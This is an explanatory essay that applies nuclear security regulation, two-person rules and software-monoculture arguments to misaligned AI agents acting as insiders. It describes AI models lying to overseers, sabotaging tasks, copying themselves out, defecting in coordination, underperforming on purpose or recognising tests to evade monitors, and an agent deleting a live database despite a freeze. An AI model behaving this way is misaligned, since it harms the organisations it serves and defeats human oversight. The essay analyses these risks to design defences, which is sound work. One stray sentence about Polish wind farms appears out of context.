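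In February 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to plan how they would keep the reactor and its spent fuel cool after a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site, using whatever equipment was readily available. Inspectors found that the plans differed widely from plant to plant, so the commission issued more guidance and inspected every plant again in 2005. A broader security rule in 2009 included fire strategies of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

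These plans work the same way whether a terrorist or an electrical fault starts the fire. The commission therefore uses both approaches Jackson and the opponents of general resilience argue over. It describes an attacker for the guards to stop, and for attacks they can't stop, it requires recovery measures that don't depend on the cause. But crews would have to carry out those measures at a damaged site, and the plans don't assume that the plant's own control systems are working against the crews.

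### Pressure from the industry

Before the commission settled the 2003 threat, its staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry and others for comment. Companies objected to including some weapons, arguing that defending against them would cost too much or that only an enemy state would use them. After receiving the comments, the staff dropped certain weapons from their recommendations and decided against a larger truck bomb. Officials told GAO that they made these changes because of further intelligence analysis, not the objections. GAO did not claim to have disproved this, but concluded that the process made it appear that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat.

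The commissioners then removed two more weapons that their staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant. They judged that private guards could not reasonably defend against these weapons, but had no written criteria for what was reasonable. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group POGO, went further than GAO in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, where she called the industry's influence inappropriate.

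GAO recommended that the staff who assess the threat not also collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners state in advance how they decide what is unreasonable. The commission accepted the first idea in practice. Its threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before companies comment, according to GAO's later record of the recommendation. Officials had resisted written criteria because these would limit the commissioners' discretion.

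### Mock attacks and the 2026 proposal

The commission tests each plant with force-on-force inspections, in which a trained team tries to reach a target set while the plant's guards try to stop it. The teams usually stage three attacks over three days, using laser equipment instead of live weapons. After 2001 the commission began inspecting each plant every three years instead of every eight. GAO's auditors watched three inspections and judged one plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". At another inspection, information about the planned attack leaked and may have helped the guards. The plants only simulate calls to the police, so the exercises don't test whether outside help would arrive.

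In June 2026 the commission proposed to loosen the rules for how plants defend against the design basis threat, without changing the threat itself. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant, cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and require each guard to take part in a full exercise every three years instead of every year. Plants could also rely partly or wholly on outside police, though relying on them alone would need the commission's approval. The commission expects the whole proposal, which also covers areas such as drug testing, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

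The commission argues that plants now have mature training programmes and should be free to use newer technology. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, Edwin Lyman replies that the changes are simply meant to save owners money. He also warns that local police have other duties and could arrive late. Public comments on the proposal closed on 27 July 2026. A written description of the threat guarantees little if regulators loosen the tests, so a regulator who copied the model for AI would have to protect the tests as well as the description.

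### AI systems as thieves' targets and as insiders

AI developers already have something similar for the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, describes five levels of attacker by skill, staff, time and budget. An attacker at the third level has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. At the fifth, a state assigns a thousand specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion. A developer can use these levels to decide which attackers its security must stop. Google DeepMind tied the safety thresholds for its models to RAND's levels in February 2025.

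RAND's security levels deal with attackers who steal the model. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers models that act as attackers. Under the code, signatories should protect themselves against insiders, including models that sabotage work or copy themselves out of the company.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a memo from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, urges the US government to treat misaligned AI as an insider risk. The memo defines an insider by authorised access and actions that damage national security, whether deliberate or accidental. AI models now have that access, since they run on classified military networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used the defence department's AI platform. In laboratory tests, models have lied to overseers,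 sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves. But most government insider-threat programmes define an insider as a person or as personnel, so they may not cover AI.

The memo recommends testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and monitors. It concedes that misbehaviour in a contrived test doesn't show that a model would misbehave in use.

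They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human employees, which is doubtful for coordinated defection. An insider programme is designed to find the one employee whose conduct is unusual. If every copy of a model has the same disposition to defect, no copy will look unusual. But an employer can record everything a model does and test it thousands of times before giving it any access, which it can't do with a person. Insider programmes would therefore need more than a new definition to cover AI.

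### A threat table for a misaligned AI

A design basis threat for AI would need to include an insider like the one in the Apollo memo and describe its strength as precisely as RAND describes a thief's. A hypothetical water company, for example, has 24 pumping stations. AI agents run the pumps, set chlorine doses, order repairs and answer the telephone. They come from two model lineages, each running 12 stations. The regulator requires the company to keep water flowing to hospitals and most homes if agents with the following attributes defect.

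| Attribute | Value for the water company | Evidence that could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | All 300, acting in the same hour | Computing bills and the cloud provider's own logs |
| Access | Every pump, dosing unit and repair order, but no hand valves | Lists of permissions, and engineers' attempts to exceed them |
| Knowledge of the fallbacks | The whole emergency plan and the staff rota | A search of every file the agents can open |
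| Ability to communicate | A shared work log, and no need for messages | Network tests, and trials that give separate copies the same opportunity |
| Lineages involved | One in the basic case, both in the severe case | Suppliers' records of base models and training data, and joint tests |
| Time to prepare | Six months | The age of each model version, and the interval between independent checks |
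| Outside help | One deceived employee, and the power company's AI | Trials of whether staff obey false instructions, and a list of neighbours' suppliers |

At a nuclear plant, the number of attackers largely decides how many guards the owner needs. The number of instances matters less at the water company, because ten agents can stop 12 pumps as easily as 300 can. The company mainly needs to know how many stations it would lose at once, which depends on the lineages involved. If running a station by hand takes two people on each of three shifts, each station needs six people a day. The company would then need 72 trained people if one lineage defects and 144 if both do, not counting days off. With 90, it could run every lost station if one lineage defects but only 15 of the 24 if both do, and it would have to decide beforehand which 15.

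The company can measure access better than most of the other values. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests giving an AI system test questions drawn from its job and studying the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, the organisation lists the permissions the system would need to carry it out, then removes any that the right answer doesn't require. In the paper's example, an assistant has to summarise 11 pages of handwritten notes, some without secrecy markings, for an analyst with limited clearance. The right answer is to propose the missing markings for a person to check, so the assistant doesn't need permission to edit the notes or to summarise unmarked lines.

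The method was worked through on a single invented question, not tried on a real system. It also starts from mistakes, and a deliberate attacker could use a permission that no mistake had exposed. An engineer at the water company would still have to go through the whole list and ask what an attacker could do with each item.

The company should assume that the agents know everything on its network, including any details of the fallbacks. The commission similarly assumes that attackers know which equipment to destroy. The company could still keep some decisions on paper, such as which 15 stations to staff and who orders the switch to manual operation.

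Communication is harder to test, because copies of one model might defect together without exchanging a message. Checking only the network would therefore underestimate how well they can coordinate. Testers could give isolated copies the same apparent chance to sabotage a pump and count how many take it. If many did, that would be strong evidence of the danger, but a test in which none did would be only weak evidence of safety, because the model may have recognised the test.

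The company can shorten the agents' time to prepare by having an outside engineer compare the pump settings and saved programs with a protected copy every month. If the engineer does this well, no hidden change can survive much longer than a month, though the agents could still spend six months planning. In the nuclear rules, employees assist armed outsiders. Here the AI is already inside, and the help might come from a worker who believes a false repair order or from an AI system at the power company that cuts power to the pumps.

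The commission could study hundreds of terrorist attacks to estimate group size, but nobody has such a record for AI defection. Most of the values in a design basis threat for AI would have to come from what the agents could do with the access they have. That evidence is weaker, but the company has more control over the threat than a nuclear plant does. It can withdraw a permission or retire a model, whereas a plant can't control which weapons terrorists bring.

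The regulator would then need an equivalent of the mock attack, in which testers with the permissions in the table would try to cut off the water, within limits that protected customers. People should play the AI's part in some exercises, because a model that intended to defect could perform badly on purpose.

Whoever fills in the values will face the same pressure the commission's staff did. AI developers may call a joint defection by two lineages far-fetched, and the water company may say it can't afford 54 more trained workers. GAO's recommendations would help here too. The analysts should finish their estimate before they hear from the companies. If officials then choose a weaker attacker, they should write down their reasons and say who is responsible for dealing with the stronger one.

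### Objections to a written threat

A written threat may encourage people to defend only against that threat. In the standard mock attacks, the attacking team can use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the description, so a plant can pass repeatedly without anyone learning how it would fare against a stronger force. The water company might likewise train 72 people for the basic case and stop there.

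The commission says that it never meant the design basis threat to represent the worst case, and that it expects guards to fight a stronger attacker, though less effectively. GAO reported that the commission had also approved optional exercises beyond the written threat for plants that clearly won their first two mock attacks. The plans for large fires also help against attackers the written threat doesn't cover. Companies without a written threat usually plan for software that simply stops, a much weaker threat than any in the table.

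AI capabilities may also advance faster than regulators can write rules. Almost four years passed between the commission's 2003 orders and the 2007 rule. A company that replaced its AI models every six months would have gone through about eight versions in that time. Utility Dive reported that the commission's guide to plant cybersecurity was 13 years old when the commission updated it. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release (NRC, 2026) that its security rules had for too long reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

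The commission's two layers partly address this. A legislature or regulator could fix the seven attributes in a rule and leave the values to guidance, which it could revise whenever an operator installed a new model or granted new permissions. The 2003 orders also show that a regulator can act before it finishes a rule. The drawback of the faster method is that the public can't easily check secret values, so a regulator under industry pressure could let them become outdated without anyone outside noticing.

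A more basic objection is that AI attackers may not have fixed limits. The design basis threat describes a limited force attacking one plant, with the rest of the country ready to help. In a coordinated defection, AI systems might shut down many water companies and police dispatch systems on the same day. An AI system much more capable than its operators might also find a method that nobody thought to put in the table.

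Some of the limits, such as the hand valves, don't depend on how clever the AI is, so the access row is the most useful one against a very capable system. The rows on knowledge and outside help are the least reliable. A regulator could cover the wider attack with a second table for a whole region, in which the water, power and telephone companies all lose their AI systems on the same day and nobody can send help from outside. The companies would have to show what they could keep running for a week. They might discover that all three were counting on the same emergency generators.

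## The two-person rule when both approvers run on one model

A water company can keep its AI agents away from the hand valves, but some dangerous actions, such as changing a relay setting or releasing a large payment, have to go through systems that agents run. Many organisations require a second person to approve such actions, so that one disloyal employee can't do serious harm alone. This two-person rule was meant for insiders who intend harm, whereas spare pumps and second data centres protect mainly against accidents.

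### Two people in a no-lone zone

The US applies the strictest version of the rule to its nuclear weapons. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction for every unit that handles the weapons, requires "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening programme, know the task's safety requirements and be able to promptly detect a wrong or unauthorised act. If one begins such an act, the other must step in at once.

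The Air Force counts it as a violation if a person alone in the zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person does nothing. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard at the entrance may not serve as the second person for someone inside. A 2013 Department of Defense directive also excludes anyone with access to Sigma 14, the Energy Department's category for information on how to defeat a weapon's protections against unauthorised detonation. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the two launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both.

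Two instances of an AI model could meet the Air Force's requirement to understand the task, probably better than most people, but they would do badly on the other requirements. Separating the keys doesn't stop software that runs in both places from turning both, and an AI system that maintains the protections also knows how to defeat them.

### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied about 1.5 million classified documents. System administrators keep computers running and often have access to everything stored on them. In June 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander told the House Select Intelligence Committee that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, mostly contractors, and was working on a two-person rule.

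A month later, Schneier (2013) quoted a news report on the plan in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Administrators would need another administrator present to access or move key information, and only teams of two could enter the server rooms. Alexander said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. The US Navy had adopted a similar rule for encryption keys after one of its warrant officers, John Walker, sold keys to the Soviet Union. Schneier, a security specialist, considered the measure effective but expensive.

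The agency struggled to carry out the rule, which was one of 40 measures it adopted to prevent another such leak, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). In August 2016, auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the agency had only partly introduced two-person control in its data centres, and that server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites they visited. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the agency's own inspector general still found the controls improperly implemented, and Defense One (2019) reported the same weakness a year later. If an intelligence agency needed more than six years to introduce two-person control after the worst leak in its history, ordinary companies will probably be tempted to let software do the second check.

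Alexander also planned to cut about 90% of the agency's system administrators and automate their work, as ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported. This would leave far fewer people who could betray the agency. But a two-person rule doesn't cover automated work unless somebody decides what counts as the second person.

### Keys, invoices and accomplices

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed a general form of the two-person rule, "separation of privilege", among their principles for designing secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

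David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They called it separation of duty, now usually separation of duties, and it means that no one person can complete a sensitive action. When a company buys goods, for example, one employee orders them, another records their arrival, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who did all four jobs could pay a company that doesn't exist for goods that never came. With the jobs divided, the records should match reality unless some employees conspire. Clark and Wilson accepted that conspiracy would defeat the rule, but thought it worked well in practice. They suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators could work together only by luck.

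The two-person rule assumes that the second person probably doesn't share the first one's motive, and that looking for an accomplice is dangerous because a loyal colleague may report the attempt.

Human insiders sometimes violate both assumptions. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984. In June she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons. Two of them, a long-serving favourite and a recent addition, then conspired to kill her. The same event had given both men a motive, so their earlier loyalty was a poor guide to the chance that both would turn.

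The 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland didn't require disloyalty. Two managers had to act together to open the vault. Thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced both men to help and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. In Rausand's terms, the threat was the root cause, and the coupling factor was that the thieves could reach both managers' families.

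A second person may also notice a problem and do nothing. The US Army major Nidal Hasan justified suicide bombing in front of colleagues and superiors for years before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009. Nobody started proceedings to remove him, partly because the process was slow and cumbersome. His formal evaluations were all positive because the army was short of middle-ranking officers and his superiors were under pressure not to make trouble with poor ratings. Watchers may also steal. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

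The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. In its reports from 2020 to 2024, roughly half of the frauds involved more than one person, and the typical loss rose with the number of people. The survey covers only frauds that were discovered, so it leaves out employees who gave up because the scheme needed an accomplice. The figures therefore don't show that separation of duties is useless, but they do show that accomplices are not especially rare among those who go ahead.

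### One disposition, many copies

Suppose one approver in 100 is disloyal. If a company pairs approvers at random and their loyalties are independent, both are disloyal in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 pair in 10,000. Even these two have a problem, because neither knows about the other. A disloyal approver who sounds out a random colleague will approach a loyal one 99 times in 100.

Suppose both approvers are instances of one AI model, and there is a 1% chance the model would defect. If the copies share one disposition, both would defect in 1 case in 100. Neither would have to recruit the other, because each could expect the other to approve a harmful request, as it would itself in the other's position.

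The harm is also distributed differently. Among 10,000 independent human pairs, a company should expect about one disloyal pair and will almost never have more than a handful. With 10,000 pairs of AI copies, there is a 99% chance that none is disloyal and a 1% chance that all are. An inspector who found 100 human pairs honest would learn something about the rest, but little about whether they included a rare disloyal pair. The same inspection of AI copies would be nearly useless if the model behaved well only while defection was unlikely to succeed.

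This comparison overstates how independent human approvers are. Friends ask for the same shift, colleagues share grievances, and a manager can order a subordinate to sign. If 1 employee in 100 were disloyal, and a disloyal employee had a 10% chance of being paired with another, both approvers would be disloyal in 1 pair in 1,000.

Copies of a model don't always act alike, because they receive different instructions and have seen different documents, so treating them as identical may also overstate the risk. If the first copy defects in 1 case in 100 and the second would join it only half the time, both would defect in 1 case in 200. The difference in what they have read matters a great deal against some attacks. For example, an outsider might plant a hidden instruction in an email that only the first copy reads, and the second copy could well refuse the resulting request. Two copies are therefore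 a reasonable defence against an outsider who tricks one of them, provided that the first copy doesn't pass on the malicious text in its request. They offer much less protection against a disposition that came from training.

### Judges that favour similar models

No one has measured how often copies of a model would approve one another's sabotage in ordinary use. Researchers studying a milder problem have found that AI models tend to be lenient when they grade the work of models like themselves.

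*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how similar two models are that accounts for chance agreement. Two approvers that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Only agreement above 82% suggests that their errors are related. The researchers then had models grade other models' answers. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2, graded roughly 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's capability. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors grew more alike as the models became more capable.

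Arjun Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found that models could recognise their own writing and scored it more generously than human graders did. The better a model was at recognising its own work, the more strongly it preferred that work. Goel and colleagues found that this bias extends to models that are merely similar, which is more worrying for a company with two suppliers.

These judges were grading answers for quality, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they intended to help one another. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026. But the experiments show that a model can be a biased approver without any ill intent, so using two similar approvers would be a problem for a company even if it were sure that neither would defect.

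### Putting a number on independence

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026) is about software companies that use AI models to write code, protect it and attack it in tests. Standards for checking software have long treated reviewers as independent if they belong to a separate organisation with its own methods and budget. Ghanem argues that this no longer works, because two companies can meet all these conditions and still use the same model. He proposes measuring independence for each pair of systems.

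His formula builds on work that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. If a builder makes flaws and a reviewer looks for them, then

chance that a flaw gets through = (builder's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when both agents do badly on the same cases. For example, an AI agent at a power company might propose changes to relay settings, and a second agent might approve or reject them. Half the changes are routine and half are unusual. The first agent proposes a dangerous setting in 2% of routine cases and 18% of unusual ones, or 10% on average. The second misses a dangerous setting in 10% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, or 30% on average. If the errors were independent, 3% of all changes would be dangerous and approved. Instead, the rate is 4.6%, because both agents do worse on the unusual cases.

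Ghanem calls the ratio between the two figures the coincident-failure ratio. Here it is 4.6 ÷ 3, or about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the failures were independent. A company would estimate the ratio by planting flaws that the builder had no part in making and comparing how often the reviewer misses those with how often it misses the builder's own. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

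He lists six things that two systems can share:

- training data
- a base model
- training methods and supplier
- the tools and instructions around the model
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against

Buying from another supplier mainly changes the training methods. Two suppliers may still train on much the same public text or build on the same base model, as with the bank's payment systems.

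The paper reports no experiment of its own. Ghanem hypothesizes that models sharing these things fail together across building, defending and testing, and he describes results that would refute this. He also says that when a company judges how far it can automate an action, it should give no credit to reviewers that share the builder's origins, however many it has. His own formula makes that rule look too strict for honest mistakes, since the second agent in the relay example still catches 54% of the first one's dangerous settings.

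The strict rule is about right for a shared disposition to defect. If there is a 1% chance that the model is disloyal, the chance that both approvers are disloyal is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent, so the ratio is 100. The proposed test wouldn't reveal this, because a disloyal approver could reject every planted flaw while it suspected a test, and the company would record a ratio close to 1.

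### The price of a better second approver

Models of different lineages are the easiest replacement for two copies of one model. Ghanem reviews studies in which mixed groups of models made fewer joint errors, though their errors were far from independent. These studies don't show whether models of different lineages would also refuse to defect together. The company has to pay for a second supplier and a second set of tests, and it has more disputes to settle. If two approvers each wrongly reject 2% of good requests and their errors are unrelated, a company with 2,000 such requests a day would have to look into about 79 rejections, compared with 40 if the approvers were copies that made identical errors.

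The Gradient Institute also suggests a low-effort precaution, treating unanimous agreement in a new or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign. This is hard to apply to routine requests, where everyone expects agreement.

A company can also give the approvers different information. If the second agent sees only the first agent's written reason, it is checking only how well that reason is written. At the power company, it could instead receive a technician's reading from the relay and a protected copy of the approved settings. Clark and Wilson's purchasing example works the same way, because the person who counts the boxes doesn't depend on the person who ordered them. Gathering the extra evidence takes technicians' time. It protects against false information and honest errors, but an approver that meant to defect would see the correct reading and approve the request anyway.

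Different incentives are harder to arrange. A company can pay a human checker for finding problems, or give the job to somebody whose budget would suffer from a fraud. A developer could train an AI approver with rewards for rejecting planted bad requests, but that might teach it to reject too much or to recognise planted requests, and the developer would struggle to tell whether its underlying disposition had changed. Putting the two agents in different companies doesn't help much either, since a defecting system by definition acts against whoever deploys it.

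Ordinary programs with fixed rules avoid the problem of disposition. A program that rejects any relay setting outside a certain range does so no matter which agent proposed it. Ghanem prefers such checks wherever they exist, but says their weakness is coverage. They can catch a setting that is out of range, but not one that is within range and wrong for that day's conditions. Somebody also has to write the rules, and the AI agents must not be able to change them.

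He recounts a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The users restored the data from a backup. The supplier responded by automatically separating live data from development data, which protects the live data whether or not the agent obeys instructions.

Making one approver human comes closest to restoring the original rule. If 1 person in 100 is disloyal and the AI model has a 1% chance of being so, the chance that both are disloyal would again be 1 in 10,000, provided the two are independent. But a defecting AI system could also get a harmful request past a loyal human who is tired. If the human approves 5% of harmful requests through inattention, a system that could keep trying would get at least one of 20 through about 64% of the time. A company can prevent this by suspending the agent and investigating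 the first time a person rejects a harmful request. An attempt would then be as risky for the AI system as approaching a loyal colleague is for a human traitor.

People also lose their independence if they see the machine's answer first. Ghanem cites an experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In another, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on an AI system when they had to form their own view before seeing its recommendation. Ghanem therefore wants approvers to record a decision before they see the machine's advice. He would also plant faults to check that they are paying attention, and would be suspicious of anyone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes.

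The main drawback of human approval is the time it takes. If the 2,000 daily requests take three minutes each, they need 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. Companies will resist paying for that, and the reviewers would probably start clicking "approve" without reading. Refusing to automate can also mean giving up useful work. In the final round of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

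Ghanem proposes letting machines act alone, within limits set by a named person, when an action is easy to undo and does little harm. People would approve the actions that are harmful or hard to reverse. If only 40 of the 2,000 requests were of that kind, one person could check them in two hours. An agent could sort security alerts unsupervised, but a person would have to approve changes to the code that controls who can log in. Only people could change the limits.

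An adversary might exploit a rule that requires human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Opening one circuit breaker is easy to undo, so a power company might let agents do it without approval. If defecting agents opened 600 in an hour, no single action would have needed a human signature, but repair crews would face days of work. The company would have to limit the total number of breakers that all agents can open in a given time, and enforce that limit with a fixed program outside the agents' control. Operators might need to exceed the limit quickly during a storm, so the company would also need two people on duty who could lift it together.

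## The 2003 report on Windows as a monoculture

In a monoculture, many users rely on one product, so one flaw reaches them all. Two approvers that run on one AI model are a small monoculture. The best-known argument about monoculture in computing concerns Microsoft Windows. In September 2003, seven security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, called its dominance a danger to national security in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The report noted that Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002.

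Geer and colleagues thought that a computer attack could threaten a whole society by hitting something unique, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or by spreading from machine to machine until nobody could stop it. A government can assign experts to protect a few unique targets, but not every desktop computer. Redundancy was a cheap and proven protection against random faults, they wrote, but did little against a spreading attack, because whatever took over the first computer could take over the identical spares.

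They had in mind recent worms, programs that copy themselves between computers. Nimda, in 2001, could enter through any of five flaws. Slammer, in January 2003, used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. Slammer disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for almost five hours, while the reactor was shut down for other reasons. SoBig spread by email a month before the report came out.

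### A cap of 50 percent

The report's main remedy was a rule that no operating system could run more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. Such a cap can reduce the damage by more than half. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, explained that attackers prefer common products, and that an infection spreads faster when each attempt is more likely to reach a vulnerable machine. Suppose an infected computer contacts 1.5 others before its owner cleans it. If 94% of computers are vulnerable, it infects 1.41 on average and the outbreak grows, but if 50% are vulnerable, it infects 0.75 and the outbreak dies out.

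A fast worm spreads despite this protection. David Moore and colleagues estimated in 2003 that Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers and reached 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Only about 1 internet address in 57,000 belonged to an infected machine, but each one tried thousands of addresses a second. A cap would have reduced the number of computers Slammer infected but not stopped it from spreading.

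Geer and colleagues also wanted to make it easier for customers to leave Windows. They would have required Microsoft to offer Office with equal features on Linux and Apple computers, or to publish enough technical detail for competitors to build replacements. They thought customers harmed by security flaws should be able to sue. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would only create two monopolies.

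Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that had Microsoft as a client. Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, reported that the company gave his last day as the day before the report was published, although Geer had introduced himself to reporters as an employee on the day of publication. @stake and Microsoft both denied that Microsoft was involved. Fisher's *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (2003) quotes Geer as saying that nine academics had declined to sign the report because it was "too hot for their position", though one of them told Fisher he had other reasons. Nobody has shown that Microsoft intervened. But researchers who depend on a dominant supplier's money have a reason to keep quiet about its dominance, and this would also make it harder for a regulator to get candid advice on concentration among AI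 developers.

### Guarding one system well

In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith, a security architect at Microsoft, replied to Geer that companies standardise because buying, running and maintaining one system is cheaper. A company that writes its own programs would also have to rewrite them for each system. He argued that living things vary in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry, and that computers likewise vary in their firewalls and antivirus software. He added that the risk of a design defect grounding one type of aircraft doesn't lead airlines to buy as many types as possible.

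The airline comparison fits random faults well. A defect usually shows up in one or two aircraft first, and regulators can then ground the rest. But someone who discovered the defect and wanted to cause harm could exploit it in every aircraft on the same day.

Schneier later criticized the report he had signed. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and updates. Diversity also requires money and expertise, and he thought that one system locked down by experts was far safer than two run by less expert people. He added that two systems were little better than one, and contrasted them with the hundreds of varieties of potato that South American farmers grow. Bradner (2004) doubted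 that a buyer could find more than three operating systems for personal computers. Weimer (2003), writing on a security mailing list, said that diversity would "just make things worse" for companies that couldn't afford staff equally skilled on every system.

Whether the critics are right depends on what the company fears losing. Suppose an expert team runs a single system with a 5% chance of a break-in each year. With two systems and less expert staff, each system has a 10% chance. If a break-in anywhere opens the whole network, the risk of losing everything rises from 5% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If each break-in stays inside one system, that risk falls from 5% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), as long as the break-ins are independent. A bank guarding customer records might care more about the 19%, while a power company that needs at least one working control room might care more about the 1%.

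Geer himself, in a later article for ACM Queue, described whether security gains or loses from having all computers alike as a "head-scratching question".

### Attacks on configuration, technology and trust

In October 2007, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gathered experts to advise the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) reports that the experts divided attacks into three classes and concluded that software diversity helps against only one.

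| Attack on | What it exploits | Uniform software | Mixed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a computer | Helps, because experts can perfect one setup | Hurts, because staff have more setups to get wrong |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Hurts, because one flaw opens every machine | Helps |
| Trust | A computer's readiness to accept requests from its neighbours | Needs separate defences | Hurts, because the attacker can enter through the weakest machine |

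Owners of the Polish wind and solar farms had left factory passwords in place, a configuration mistake that controllers from a second maker didn't protect against.

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops because they believed configuration attacks were the most common. They expected attackers to turn to software flaws once configuration mistakes were fixed, so they also recommended varying the software automatically and reducing trust between machines. They had no data on how common each class of attack was, and suspected that only the National Security Agency did. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009), they again supported a monoculture combined with automated diversity.

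### Randomised memory layout

Microsoft had already chosen this approach. Naraine (2006) reported in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that the company would scramble code in its next operating system, Windows Vista, and that Geer felt "total vindication".

The technique, address space layout randomisation, defends against attackers who need to know where things are in a computer's memory. A program might reserve space for a 100-character name but, because of a programmer's mistake, accept 500 characters. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the instructions the processor should run next. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can replace the address and take control. If every copy of the program keeps its instructions in the same place, the same input works on all of them.

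With randomised layout, the operating system loads a program's instructions at an unpredictable position in memory. The program works as before, but an attack nearly always uses the wrong address and crashes it. Vista chose among 256 positions for its system files. A worm that tried one address on each of a million such computers would take over about 3,900 and crash the program on the others.

Those crashes seriously limit the method's value for essential services, because an attacker who only wants to stop the water or the power still succeeds. Schneider noted that the method turns break-ins into outages, which command systems can't tolerate either. The protection also depends on chance. Hovav Shacham, who spoke at the Air Force workshop, had shown with colleagues in 2004 that an attacker could defeat a version with 65,536 possible positions in under four minutes on average, because the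 web server they attacked restarted with the same layout after every crash. Randomisation does nothing against someone who logs in with a valid password, as the attackers in Ukraine did.

### Flaws that operating systems share

Mixing operating systems protects against software flaws only if the systems have different flaws. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) checked whether they do, using 2,270 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for 11 server systems between 1994 and 2011. They were designing groups of at least four servers that keep giving correct answers when one is compromised. An attacker can compromise several servers with a single unknown flaw if they all run the same system, but needs two unknown flaws at once if the servers share none.

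| Pair of systems | Flaws listed for each | Shared | Shared, on a stripped-down server attacked over a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat, both versions of Linux | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD, which have a common ancestor | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 | 1 |
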